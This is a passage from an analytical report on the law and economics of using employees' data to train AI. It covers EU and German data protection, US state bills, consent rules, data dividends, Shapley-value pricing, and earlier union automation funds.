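Consent is the obvious legal basis for using employees' data to train AI, but the GDPR requires employees to give it freely and lets them withdraw it. European regulators doubt that most employees can refuse their employer without fearing the consequences, so a consent form included in a new clerk's hiring papers would be very weak evidence of free consent. German law recognises that an employee may consent freely if, for example, she gains an economic advantage. A shop would have a much better case if it offered clerks €200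 for a one-day recording session and never told managers who had declined.

The shop might also want to train AI on recordings it made to catch fraud. Under the GDPR's rule on purpose limitation, an employer must collect personal data for a specific purpose and normally can't reuse it for an incompatible one. Whether two purposes are compatible depends on how closely they are linked, what people could expect, how sensitive the data is, how the new use may affect them and what safeguards apply. The shop could argue that both uses concern refunds and that it will remove names. The clerks could answer that they had no reason to expect the new use and that they might lose their jobs because of it. The clerks seem to have the better argument, although removing names would help the shop.

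For new recordings, the shop would probably rely on its "legitimate interest", which involves three questions. The first is whether the shop has a lawful aim, and building a refund agent is one. The second is whether it needs these recordings or could use invented refunds or paid volunteers instead. The third is whether the clerks' interests outweigh the shop's. Recording one program for two weeks is far easier to justify than recording every screen for a year.

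A German case suggests how courts might treat intrusive monitoring to collect AI training data. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court considered an employer that had logged a programmer's keystrokes and taken regular screenshots, then dismissed him for private work. It ruled that the employer could not use the evidence because it had monitored him without a concrete suspicion of a crime or other serious breach. The decision came before the GDPR applied and concerned discipline, so an AI developer could argue that its own case is different. But the court objected to the recording itself, which would be much the same in an AI project.

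Employers have a reasonable complaint that the legitimate interest test is hard to apply. The existing guidance predates the GDPR. A report from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to Germany's Social Democrats, calls for EU regulators to issue workplace guidance on when companies can rely on legitimate interest.

### Works agreements under the GDPR

Article 88 of the GDPR lets countries and collective agreements, including works agreements, set "more specific rules" for employees' data. The rules must protect employees' dignity and rights, particularly when an employer monitors staff or shares data within a corporate group. In a 2023 case about livestreaming teachers' lessons in Hesse, the EU Court of Justice ruled that such provisions must do more than repeat the GDPR.

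A works agreement can therefore specify which program the shop may record and for how long. German employers and councils had often treated the agreement itself as a lawful ground for processing data. German labour courts had largely allowed them some flexibility, according to CMS's *European Court of Justice*.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that approach on December 19, 2024, in *MK v K GmbH* (C-65/23). A works agreement must comply with the GDPR's general principles, including the requirement that data use be necessary, and courts can fully review whether it does. The ruling protects clerks from a council that concedes too much. But an employer also can't treat the council's signature as proof that a recorder is lawful, so it might be less willing to make concessions in return for that signature.

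The case also provides a rare look at a real works agreement, since German companies don't have to publish them. No public agreement appears to expressly restrict AI training on staff recordings, but the one in *MK* restricted something similar, the use of real employee data to test new software.

In 2017 K GmbH's corporate group was preparing to introduce Workday, a cloud-based personnel system. A temporary works agreement let the company send its parent a limited list of employee details to test the system, including names, start dates, places of work, and work phone numbers and email addresses. The company couldn't use Workday to manage staff during the test. It also sent the parent details about MK, an employee, that weren't on the list, including his salary, home address, date of birth, marital status and tax number.

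MK sued for €3,000. In May 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded him €200 for losing control of the additional data. He had stopped contesting the transfer of the listed data, so the court didn't decide whether the agreement itself met the GDPR's requirements.

The agreement is a useful template for agreements on AI training because it named both the permitted data and the permitted purpose. MK could compare its list of permitted data with what the company had sent. A list would work less well for screen recordings, since a screenshot captures whatever is on display. The refund clerks would do better to specify which program the shop may record and require the recorder to stop when a clerk opens anything else.

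### The AI Act's duty to inform workers

Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a "high-risk" AI system at work. High-risk systems include AI that selects job applicants, helps decide on promotions or dismissals, assigns tasks based on personal behaviour, or evaluates performance.

The duty was to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main rules for these systems to December 2, 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then will come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them later. An employer could therefore use an older performance-rating system for years without having to give this notice.

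Even after 2027, the AI Act's duty to tell workers about high-risk AI will rarely help those whose data trains AI. The refund agent processes refunds and doesn't evaluate clerks, so it probably isn't high-risk. A recorder that only collects training data may not be an AI system. If the shop later used the recordings in an AI system that ranked clerks by speed, it would have to tell the clerks first, but the AI Act wouldn't require their consent. German co-determination is much stronger because it applies when the shop introduces the recorder and lets the works council block it. The AI Act leaves countries free to keep such protections.

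### The EU's proposals on AI training

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The part that postponed the AI Act's rules is in force. The part that would change the GDPR isn't law yet, and its treatment of AI training has changed repeatedly.

The Commission's proposed Article 88c would have confirmed that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Member states opposed it in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By September, a draft mentioned legitimate interest only in an explanatory recital. IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) said this "does not give businesses the certainty they need". The member states reversed course and added a new Article 88bis to the negotiating position they adopted on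 October 21.

Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that the proposed article would let companies process personal data for AI without consent, on the basis of legitimate interest. Companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. Health data and other sensitive information could remain in training data only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.

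The privacy group noyb, by contrast, argues that the article automatically treats a company's interest as overriding, and its founder, Max Schrems, calls the result "digital expropriation". Cornelißen's reading seems more accurate, because the article refers to the existing GDPR provision that contains the balancing test. But noyb is right that the safeguards add little, since the right to object already exists.

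The Commission proposed an unconditional right to object to the use of one's data for AI, according to a note by the Council of the EU. The member states' version instead refers to the GDPR's ordinary right to object, which requires a person to give reasons related to her own situation and lets a company refuse if it has compelling grounds. Under the Commission's version, a clerk could have had her data removed from the training data without giving her employer a reason.

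Business groups argue that the current law slows European companies down. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, reports in *Wirtschaft will Entlastung beim Datenschutz* (2026) that data protection hinders the use of AI in half of companies. The survey is good evidence that companies find the rules burdensome, but it doesn't establish that they need recordings of their staff. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by Europe's education unions, urged governments to reject Article 88bis because it would open students' and educators' data to AI training.

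Another proposed article covers pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Under the member states' text, such data wouldn't count as personal for a recipient that can't identify the people. If the shop sold coded recordings to a developer, the developer might have no GDPR duties towards the clerks. The shop would still have those duties because it could match the codes to names.

The omnibus could also make it harder for workers to find out what data their employer holds. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that applied the Commission's amendments to four past disputes. In one, six Uber drivers had used the GDPR's right of access to obtain data on how Uber's systems matched and rated them. According to the study, Uber could more easily have refused under the amendments if the drivers had wanted the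 data as evidence for an employment dispute. The Commission defends the package as a simplification that could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Some access requests are surely a burden, but a clerk may have no other way to learn whether her employer kept her recordings.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Cornelißen reports that Germany's main objection was the text's weak protection of trade secrets, so the vote is poor evidence that the government wants to keep staff data out of AI training. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations over the final text can begin only after that. The proposals don't appear to affect section 87, so a German works council could still block a screen recorder even if Article 88bis became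 law.

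## US state laws: consent and bans on selling worker data

US workers have no counterpart to the German works council, so a right to refuse has to come from a contract or a statute. No state appears to have banned the sale of workers' messages to AI developers. A bill in Washington state would ban such sales. A California bill against training AI on workers' personal information failed in May 2026.

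### Washington's Worker Data Privacy Act

Representative Mary Fosse is sponsoring the Washington bill, partly in response to the Spirit sale. She complained that employers can treat workers' messages "essentially like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs" (Wilkins, 2026, *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*).

Fosse's bill would stop employers from selling or transferring data collected from their workers, such as emails and Slack messages, for AI training. The ban would cover even de-identified records, whereas most privacy laws stop applying once nobody can link a record to a person. The bill would protect the refund clerks' records because the clerks produced them, even if their names were removed.

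It is less clear whether the bill would stop an employer from training its own models on worker data. Wilkins writes that it would effectively bar this too, but the specific rules he describes concern sales and transfers. A ban limited to those would not have stopped Meta, which recorded its own staff to train its own models. Unless the final text mentions in-house training, an employer could argue that the ban does not apply because the data never left the company.

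Wilkins doesn't say who could enforce the law. In early December 2026, the bill was still a proposal, and the legislature meets in January. Cherika Carter of the Washington State Labor Council wants a law that will "protect every worker, whether they have a union or not".

The state's record on privacy gives some reason for doubt. More than 20 states have adopted privacy laws modeled on a bill introduced in Washington in 2019, but Washington itself has never passed one, according to *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation* (Kaste, 2026). Fosse also co-sponsored House Bill 1672, on electronic monitoring. Under the text published by the Washington State Legislature, employers could use monitoring data only for the purpose and period they had announced to employees, so an employer that recorded screens to catch fraud couldn't have used the recordings to train a refund agent.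 The bill stalled in the House in 2025 and returned in 2026, according to Williams Kastner's *Washington Advances Bills Regulating Employer Use of AI and Electronic Monitoring*.

### What California's privacy law gives employees

The California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees of larger private companies since 2023. They have rights to notice, access and deletion, can restrict the sale of their information, and are protected from discrimination for using these rights (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2027*, 2026).

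A Californian refund clerk could use the act to find out what her employer's screen recorder had captured about her, but the act doesn't require her consent. She couldn't simply refuse, though she could object that a year of recordings was excessive, because the act requires a company's use of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose.

Her right to restrict sales is an opt-out, so the employer may sell her data until she objects. The right doesn't apply when the employer trains its own model, because nothing is sold. And since the act excludes de-identified information, the employer could remove the clerks' names and sell the rest without offering an opt-out.

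The right to deletion covers information a company collected from the clerk, which may not include what a colleague wrote about her in archived chats. SB 923, a bill from the 2026 session, would extend the right to information about a person regardless of its source, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

### California's failed ban on training replacements

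Assemblymember Chris Ward's AB 2027 would have gone much further. It prohibited employers from using workers' personal information to train AI "to replicate, automate, or replace a worker's job", and from giving the information to anyone else for that purpose. It covered both public and private employers.

According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2027* (2026), the first version of the bill applied to any information describing how workers do their jobs, and let employers collect it only when strictly necessary for employment. On April 9, Ward narrowed the bill to "personal information" as the privacy act defines it, which excludes de-identified data. That was a large concession, because an AI agent can be trained to handle refunds using clerks' data with the names removed.

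The bill's test of purpose was also open to dispute. The shop could say that its agent will only assist the clerks. If the agent then handles half of their refunds, it does assist each clerk, but the shop also needs fewer of them. The committee suggested that Ward reconsider the bans on automation and replication, since automating dull tasks can improve a job. That was a reasonable concern, but employers could have avoided a ban on replacement alone much more easily.

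The Labor Commissioner, a public prosecutor, a worker or her union could have enforced the law. Besides damages, an employer could have faced a penalty of up to $500 per worker for each violation. For one violation against each of 200 clerks, the maximum penalty would have been $100,000, about the top of the usual price range for a company archive. The penalty might have deterred a failing start-up, but it would hardly have deterred a company the size of Meta.

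The California Chamber of Commerce called the restrictions "sweeping and unworkable". It argued that they would discourage AI tools that help workers and might interfere with handing over records for lawsuits. The committee thought the April amendments had probably fixed the problem with lawsuit records. Counties and cities objected that the bill would leave them unsure how they could train AI, and pointed out that they already bargain with their unions over its use.

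Market researchers raised a narrower objection. The bill counted independent contractors as workers, so it might have covered people paid to take part in research. The Insights Association warned in *California Bill Defeated Would Have Prohibited Synthetic Data and AI Training* that researchers then couldn't have used participants' data to create synthetic research subjects. An exemption could have solved this. The committee cited Amazon's delivery drivers to defend the broad definition of a worker, since Amazon records them although they work for separate small firms. But most of those drivers are employees of the small firms, so the example better supports the bill's broad definition of an employer.

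AB 2027 passed two committees, by votes of 5–0 and 10–3, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2027*. The Assembly Appropriations Committee then held it on May 14, which ended its progress for the session.

### The workplace AI laws California did pass

On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed four other laws, summarized in Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). None restricts the use of workplace data to train AI.

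SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Newsom vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in 2025, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). SB 951 requires employers to disclose in advance notices of mass layoffs when AI wholly or substantially caused the job losses. If the refund agent led to such a layoff, the clerks would learn of its role only after the employer had trained it. The Chamber of Commerce opposed both bills over compliance costs and potential penalties.

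The surveillance laws are narrow. AB 1883 restricts AI that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems. AB 1331 generally bans surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms. Its 2025 version also covered break rooms, cafeterias, locker rooms and lactation spaces, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331*. When lawmakers shelved that version along with AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, credited its lobbying. A broader bill on workplace surveillance tools, AB 1221, failed in February 2026, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 1221*.

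In an interview for *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called the new laws a breakthrough but said "there's much more to be done". Her second point is more relevant to workers worried about training their replacements.

### Contracts for digital replicas

California and New York regulate consent to digital replicas, one use of AI at work. Since January 1, 2025, section 927 of California's Labor Code and section 5-302 of New York's General Obligations Law have made some replica clauses unenforceable. Both laws cover contracts for personal or professional services, so they aren't limited to actors.

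Suppose a call center asks an employee to let it clone her voice and use the clone "for any purpose". The clause fails if it meets three conditions:

- It lets the company use the replica for work she would otherwise have done in person.
- It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
- Neither a lawyer nor a union represented her in the way the law requires.

A lawyer representing the worker must have negotiated the digital replica rights, and the commercial terms must be stated clearly in a document the worker signed or initialed. A union can represent the worker instead, but only if its collective agreement expressly addresses digital replicas.

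The clause fails only if it meets all three conditions, so the call center can save it by correcting one. For example, it could describe the use precisely, as "to answer refund calls until December 2028", and get her signature without involving a lawyer or union. The laws therefore protect her well against a vague clause in her hiring papers, but not against pressure to sign a specific one.

The union condition nevertheless connects a worker's individual consent to collective bargaining. A union can negotiate a minimum price, a time limit and a right to arbitration before anyone asks her to sign a consent form. Her signature then permits a use within those terms. SAG-AFTRA's film contract works this way.

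Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 6299* (2024) proposed requiring an employee's explicit consent to a specific use of her replica within the 30 days before that use, not when she was hired. Her job offer wouldn't depend on her answer, as with SAG-AFTRA's video game rule on future games, though she might still fear refusing her boss.

Like the union's replica rules, these laws don't cover ordinary AI training. Lawmakers could apply the same approach to workplace data by making a general permission to "use employee data for AI" unenforceable unless a union had negotiated the terms. They would still have to decide what counts as consent when hundreds of people wrote the records.

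### Three consent rules for ten years of staff chat

Suppose a company wants to license ten years of staff chat to an AI developer. Over that time 400 people posted messages, and 150 of them still work there. A law could let each person opt out, require each person to opt in, or ban the license unless a union agrees.

An opt-out puts the most pressure on workers, because anyone who misses the email is counted as agreeing and anyone who objects has to identify herself to her employer. An opt-in treats silence as refusal, but the company can still include the form in the hiring paperwork. In *AB 1331* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which was considering workplace surveillance, wrote that privacy shouldn't be "a commodity that one is required to exchange for the opportunity of employment". An opt-in rule could reduce the pressure by adopting the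 30-day limit from Washington's replica bill and having an outside administrator collect the answers, so that managers never learn who refused.

A union can refuse without exposing any one employee. But most private-sector workplaces have no union, and there the third rule would in effect ban all sales, even if every employee wanted to sell. The company couldn't avoid the ban by creating its own union, because federal labor law prohibits employers from dominating unions.

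Individual consent is much harder to apply to conversations between several people. If one person refuses, the company could remove only her messages, but her colleagues' replies may quote her or reveal what she said. Removing the whole conversation is safer. The table shows how much would remain if 10% of people opted out under the first rule or 60% agreed under the second, assuming each person decides independently.

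| People in the conversation | Share left under opt-out | Share left under opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 36% |
| 5 | 59% | 8% |
| 10 | 35% | Less than 1% |

With five people, for example, the opt-in figure is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Individual opt-in would therefore remove most group discussions, which are probably what the developer most wants. Supporters of a ban might welcome this. A collective decision is more practical for workers who want to be paid for their data, because it can release whole conversations on agreed terms, but it also overrides any worker who wanted her data kept private.

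The 250 people who have left are the hardest to protect. Under an opt-out, the company could send notices to old addresses and count silence as permission. Under an opt-in, it would have to exclude anyone it couldn't find and every conversation they had joined, leaving mostly recent conversations.

A union might not protect former workers either. In *Allied Chemical Workers v. Pittsburgh Plate Glass* (1971), the Supreme Court held that retirees were not part of the bargaining unit and that the employer didn't have to bargain over their benefits. The union in this example could trade former employees' messages for a raise that only current employees receive.

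The strongest rule would probably require union agreement for current staff and individual opt-in for former employees. The company would get far fewer conversations than it wants, and tracing former employees would be expensive. But without this rule, people would lose control of their messages by changing jobs. If lawmakers thought a complete ban too strict for workplaces without a union, they could allow individual opt-in there with the safeguards described above.

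### Federal limits on state laws

A state that gives unions a say over data sales has to avoid conflict with the National Labor Relations Act. In *Fort Halifax Packing v. Coyne* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a Maine law that required severance pay when a plant closed unless a contract already dealt with severance. A ban on data sales that a union could agree to relax looks similar, because it sets a minimum standard and leaves room for bargaining. Employers could argue that this veto gives unions extra leverage in bargaining over unrelated matters such as wages. The comparison with Maine's law seems stronger than this objection, but a court would have to decide.

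The federal campaign against state AI laws is a separate threat. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove a later version. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress doesn't appear to have passed a general override as of early December 2026.

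States have kept legislating. *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Newsom signed California's four workplace laws a day after Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and announced a safety agreement he called "morally binding." That agreement is voluntary and doesn't displace state law.

Supporters of a national rule argue that companies can't follow fifty sets of AI rules. The argument has some force for chat archives, because one conversation may include employees in Washington, Texas and New York. A company might have to follow the strictest state's rule for all of them or try to separate the messages by location. But employers already follow different state laws on wages and leave, so variation alone is a weak reason to override employment protections.

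The wording of Washington's bill could decide whether it survives a future federal override. The House's 2025 proposal targeted state laws regulating AI models and systems, with exceptions for some laws that treated AI like other technology. Similar federal wording could easily cover a state ban on selling workers' messages "to train AI". A ban on selling them for any purpose would look more like ordinary privacy or employment law and have a better chance of surviving. It would also affect many more businesses, so Washington's lawmakers would need exceptions for routine transfers to payroll firms, courts and companies that store workplace messages.

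## Data dividends and other ways to pay workers

Washington's bill would stop employers from selling workers' messages to AI developers, but it wouldn't entitle workers to payment, which US unions have seldom won. Proposals to pay people for data predate the current disputes, though most would pay internet users or the general public.

### From "data as labor" to AI dividends

Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018), in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, argued that technology companies treat data as free and neglect the users who create it, and proposed treating data at least partly as labor. The users they had in mind were people tagging a friend in a photo or reviewing a barbershop, according to Lanier and Weyl's summary for the Brookings Institution, *Should we treat data as labor?*. A few large platforms acquire most of this data, so they can hold its price down much as the only employer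 in a small town can hold down wages. The suggested remedies included a minimum data wage and "data labor unions", which could call strikes and certify the quality of their members' data.

Lanier and Weyl developed the idea in *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society*, published in Harvard Business Review. They proposed "mediators of individual data", voluntary groups that would represent members in dealings with companies and could not sell anyone's data permanently. They estimated that a family of four could earn up to $20,000 a year, according to The Good Men Project. Christopher Sprigman, a law professor, told the same outlet that "the money you get is likely to be crumbs". His doubt seems reasonable, since paying 340 million people $5,000 each, a quarter of the family figure, would cost about $1.7 trillion a year.

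In February 2019, shortly after becoming governor of California, Gavin Newsom asked his aides to design a "data dividend" for the state's residents. He did not indicate whether it would be a tax, a refund or something else, according to KQED's *Gov. Gavin Newsom Wants Users to Profit From Online Data*. No such dividend appears to have become law. His proposal was for consumers, so a refund clerk would presumably have qualified through her own shopping and searches, not her work.

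The largest recent proposal would pay everyone in the United States. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a 50% stake in the biggest American AI companies (McNeal, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, 2026). The fund holding this stake would be worth an estimated $7 trillion, and a 5% annual dividend would come to $350 billion, or about $1,000 a person. Most Americans support the idea, according to *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026). The British member of parliament Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund (*A Piece of the Machine*, 2026).

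These public funds avoid the hard problem of working out whose data improved which model. But a clerk would receive the same $1,000 whether her employer had sold ten years of her messages or none, and the payment would give her no more say over the next sale.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers and artists bargain jointly with AI companies. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition tends to push its price towards zero unless the producers can limit access to it. Employees can already bargain through a union, but freelancers who jointly set a price can violate US antitrust law. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask regulators for a "safe harbor" that would protect such groups.

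*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) similarly proposes "data coalitions" that would pool professionals' data and negotiate licenses. A self-employed translator could contribute her old translations, but a hospital nurse probably couldn't contribute her patient notes, because the hospital controls them. Most employees are in the nurse's position, so they would still have to bargain with their employer.

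### Why workers who sell separately get less

A person who sells her data can lower the price of other people's. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how this works on online platforms. In its model, a platform pays for data that helps it predict things its users would rather keep private. If two users are alike, one user's data reveals a lot about the other. When the first user sells, the second has less privacy left to protect and will accept a lower price. Once the second sells, the first has less to protect too.

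A platform can pay less for two people's data than for one person's. Suppose each of two people would want $50 to share her data if the other shared nothing. If the correlation between them is 0.9, the model gives a price of about $22 each when both share, so the platform gets both sets for about $44, even though both people value privacy as much as before. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem, and in some cases it makes people worse off.

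A developer training a refund agent wants to learn the refund procedure, not to predict anything about the clerk. But it has the same advantage, because one clerk's recordings can largely substitute for another's.

Suppose worker A's and worker B's recordings are each worth $60 to the developer on their own. Most of the refunds they recorded are alike, so the two sets together are worth only $70. Once the developer has one set, the other adds only $10. The developer might get both sets for little more than $20 by telling each worker that the other is about to sign. But if A and B refuse together, it loses the full $70.

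RadicalxChange's *Data coalitions and escrow agents* describes selling data separately as a race to the bottom, in which "you might as well sell it first, and sell it for less". A union can prevent this within its bargaining unit, though not at a nonunion competitor. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) points out that a dataset's value also depends on what the buyer already has. A developer that already has recordings of 50,000 refunds might pay A and B almost nothing, even if they negotiate together.

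### Dividing the money with the Shapley value

If the developer did pay $70, A and B would need a way to divide it. Researchers often use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. It gives each person the average amount she adds by joining the group, taken over every order in which the members could join.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | $60 | $10 |
| B first, then A | $10 | $60 |
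| Average | $35 | $35 |

For *n* people, the share of person *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*V*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *V*(*S*)]

Here *S* is a group that doesn't include person *i*, |*S*| is the number of people in it, and *V*(*S*) is the value of a model trained on that group's data. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one. With two workers, each weight is ½, so A's share is ½ × 60 + ½ × 10 = 35.

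*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists several attractive properties of the rule. The shares add up to the total being divided, people who contribute equally receive equal shares, and anyone who contributes nothing receives nothing. If the data serves several tasks, each person's overall share is the sum of their shares for the separate tasks.

But each worker gets $35 only if all the value belongs to the workers. The recordings earn nothing without the developer's model, so the developer could ask to be included in the calculation. With three participants, the developer's Shapley value is $43.33 and each worker's is $13.33. If A and B join a union that acts for both, there are only two participants, and neither can produce anything alone. The union and the developer then get $35 each, which raises each worker's share to $17.50, even under a rule designed to be fair.

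The exact calculation is impossible for large numbers of workers because it requires a value for every group they could form. Two hundred clerks can form 2²⁰⁰ groups, a number with 61 digits. Most of the computation goes into retraining the model for each group, according to *Local Shapley* (2026). Researchers therefore use shortcuts. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, for example, samples 64 random orders and trains small substitute models.

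Even a good estimate of the data's value depends on the examples used to test the model. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) notes that the values normally have to be recalculated for each new test example. A clerk who handles gift cards might earn a large share if the test includes gift cards and nothing if it doesn't, and the developer would probably choose the test. A union could value data by department instead of by individual, since ten departments have only 1,024 possible combinations, and pay everyone in a department equally. It could also pay all workers the same amount, which is less precise but easy for members to check.

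### What the Spirit price means per worker

Google's $10 million comes to about $588 for each of the 17,000 workers who lost their jobs when Spirit closed. That is about $57 for each of the 175,658 employee records, or less than 2 cents for each of the 600 million emails and Teams messages. These figures are generous, because workers might not receive the full price and the sale also included computer code and operating data on 763,391 flights.

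However, the price doesn't show what the archive will be worth to Google. Spirit had closed and needed cash, so it had little reason to hold out for a better offer. Google had to outbid only one serious rival and may have been willing to pay much more than it did. It also agreed to pay separately to have the records de-identified. Once it has them, it can use them in any number of models.

Developers also have trouble judging data before they buy it, because a seller that lets them inspect a whole archive has given them a copy. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the "verification paradox". A cautious buyer may offer less for data it has only sampled.

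Developers will pay far more for the right training material. The Next Web reported that Google was in talks to pay $1.5 billion for a 35-person start-up that builds coding environments. Some of that price was surely for the engineers, so it doesn't prove that Spirit's archive was cheap. The archive could also be nearly useless for training, and worth less than $588 a worker. A union should ask for a share of later income if it expects the data to be valuable, and take cash at the sale if it doubts that.

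### Whether wages already cover the data

Employers can object that they have already paid for the data. They paid a clerk for her hours, supplied the computer and kept paying her in weeks when her work lost money. She doesn't return her salary if a product fails, so it isn't obvious why she should share in an unexpected gain. An experienced clerk also teaches new colleagues as part of her job, usually without a fee for each one.

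This is a serious argument, but a new colleague can take only one job, while a developer can copy a refund agent into every refund department in the country. This makes the clerk's knowledge more valuable to her employer and riskier for her to share. Some contracts also pay people again when their employer finds a new use for their work, as screenwriters' contracts do through residuals.

The objection is more convincing for future work than for old records. An employer could tell a new clerk that it will record her screen for AI training, and she could ask for higher pay or look for a job elsewhere. A clerk who sent messages at work in 2018 could not have asked for higher pay to reflect their value as training data, because the market for such data barely existed. Even the new clerk can't bargain effectively if every large employer in her field records its staff.

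In practice, the employer and the union agree on what wages cover. An employer that believes its wages already pay for the use of workers' data to train AI can ask for a clause that expressly permits this use, and the union can then ask for something in return.

### Four ways to pay

Suppose the union does get the employer to pay. The form of payment determines who benefits and how easily the employer can avoid paying.

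| Form | Who is paid | What someone must measure | How the payer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | People recorded, or whose records the employer sells | Hours recorded or records supplied | Pay once and reuse the data indefinitely |
| Revenue share | People whose data earns income | Income from the data | Take payment in software credits, or call it a fee for services |
| Collective fund | Anyone the fund's rules cover, including former staff | A base for contributions, such as sales or AI use | Move the AI work to a company outside the agreement |
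| Wage rise | Current employees | Nothing beyond ordinary payroll | Offer a smaller raise next time, or cut staff |

A flat fee is the easiest to enforce because each worker knows what she should receive, but a raise can soon be worth more. A 1% raise for a clerk who earns $40,000 is worth $400 a year, so by the end of the second year she has received $800, compared with $500 from a flat fee of that amount. She loses the raise if the refund agent replaces her in the first year, and former employees never get it.

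Revenue shares are rare. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) examined 73 public data deals and found that only six mentioned sharing revenue with the people who produced the data. Only one of those six had a publicly known payment, which was $2,500. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas looked at 24 major deals and found that seven paid the original creators. HarperCollins, for example, licensed books at $5,000 a title and split the money equally with authors. Le Monde's journalists also get a percentage, but journalists at News Corp reportedly got nothing from its OpenAI deal, worth more than $250 million over five years. News Corp received part of its payment as credits for OpenAI's software, so a share limited to cash would exclude that part.

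De-identification makes individual royalties even harder. Jia and colleagues warn that nobody can direct a royalty to the right person once the record of who produced a file is gone. Spirit's unions wanted that record removed, for good privacy reasons. An independent administrator could keep the list of names and payment details from the developer, but someone could steal or misuse the list. Equal payments from a fund would avoid the problem because they depend on who belonged to the workforce, not on who wrote each message.

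A revenue share may also speed up the loss of work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, such as a stock-photo site, that sells both creators' work and AI images trained on that work. If the platform doesn't pay for training, a creator who sells nothing will leave and take her data with her, so the platform prices human work to let even the weaker creator keep some customers. If the platform shares AI revenue, the weaker creator will stay and supply data even if she sells nothing, so the platform no longer needs to protect her sales. The creators earn more in total, but consumers are worse off.

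The result doesn't fully apply to employees. A clerk who quits can't take her old recordings with her, so the shop has less reason to keep her happy. But if the shop needs fresh recordings to update its agent, the clerks have some of the creators' leverage. They should then be careful about accepting a payment that lets the shop keep collecting data while it cuts their hours.

### Two funds from earlier waves of automation

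US unions have bargained over machines that reproduce or replace their members' work before. In the 1940s the American Federation of Musicians feared that records and jukeboxes would replace live bands. Its members stopped making records in August 1942. Decca settled in 1943, but the other two major record companies, RCA Victor and Columbia, did not settle until November 1944.

The record companies agreed to pay a royalty on each record, from a quarter of a cent on the cheapest to five cents on a $2 record. The money went into a union fund that hired musicians to give free public concerts. This is the closest precedent for a collective data fund. The companies paid for recordings that competed with live performers, and the money reached musicians who had never made a record. Counting records sold was much simpler than working out what each performance contributed.

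The fund collected only about $4.5 million by the late 1940s, or a little over $20 for each of the union's more than 200,000 members. In 1947 the Taft-Hartley Act barred employers from paying into funds that a union alone controlled. After a second recording ban in 1948, the two sides created a new fund under an independent trustee. A data fund would face the same restriction today, so a union would probably need to manage it jointly with employers or use a similar arrangement.

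The new fund also divided the musicians. Studio players in Los Angeles objected that income from their recordings was paying for other people's concerts, and in 1958 some of them formed a rival union. Refund clerks could divide in the same way if only a few of them made useful recordings but the money went to everyone.

West Coast dockworkers made a different bargain in 1960. Their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, let employers introduce machinery and drop rules that had required extra workers. The employers agreed to pay $29 million over about five and a half years. Fully registered dockworkers got protection from layoffs, a guarantee of weekly pay if machines reduced their work, and $7,920 on retirement after 25 years. The two sides had considered basing the payments on measured savings, but a fixed sum avoided arguments over the measurements.

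Productivity rose quickly, and the employers' savings from the agreement appear to have been several times what they paid. Cargo traffic also grew, so the weekly pay guarantee went unused. The next agreement, in 1966, provided a larger fund, but casual and partially registered workers had missed the main benefits of the first. In 1971 the dockworkers struck for months, partly over work on shipping containers.

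The dockworkers could demand $29 million because employers needed them to give up rules already in their contract. Refund clerks have similar leverage only if their contract restricts recording or the use of AI. A fixed sum also carries the same risk for them, since when the parties sign, nobody knows how much an AI agent will save.

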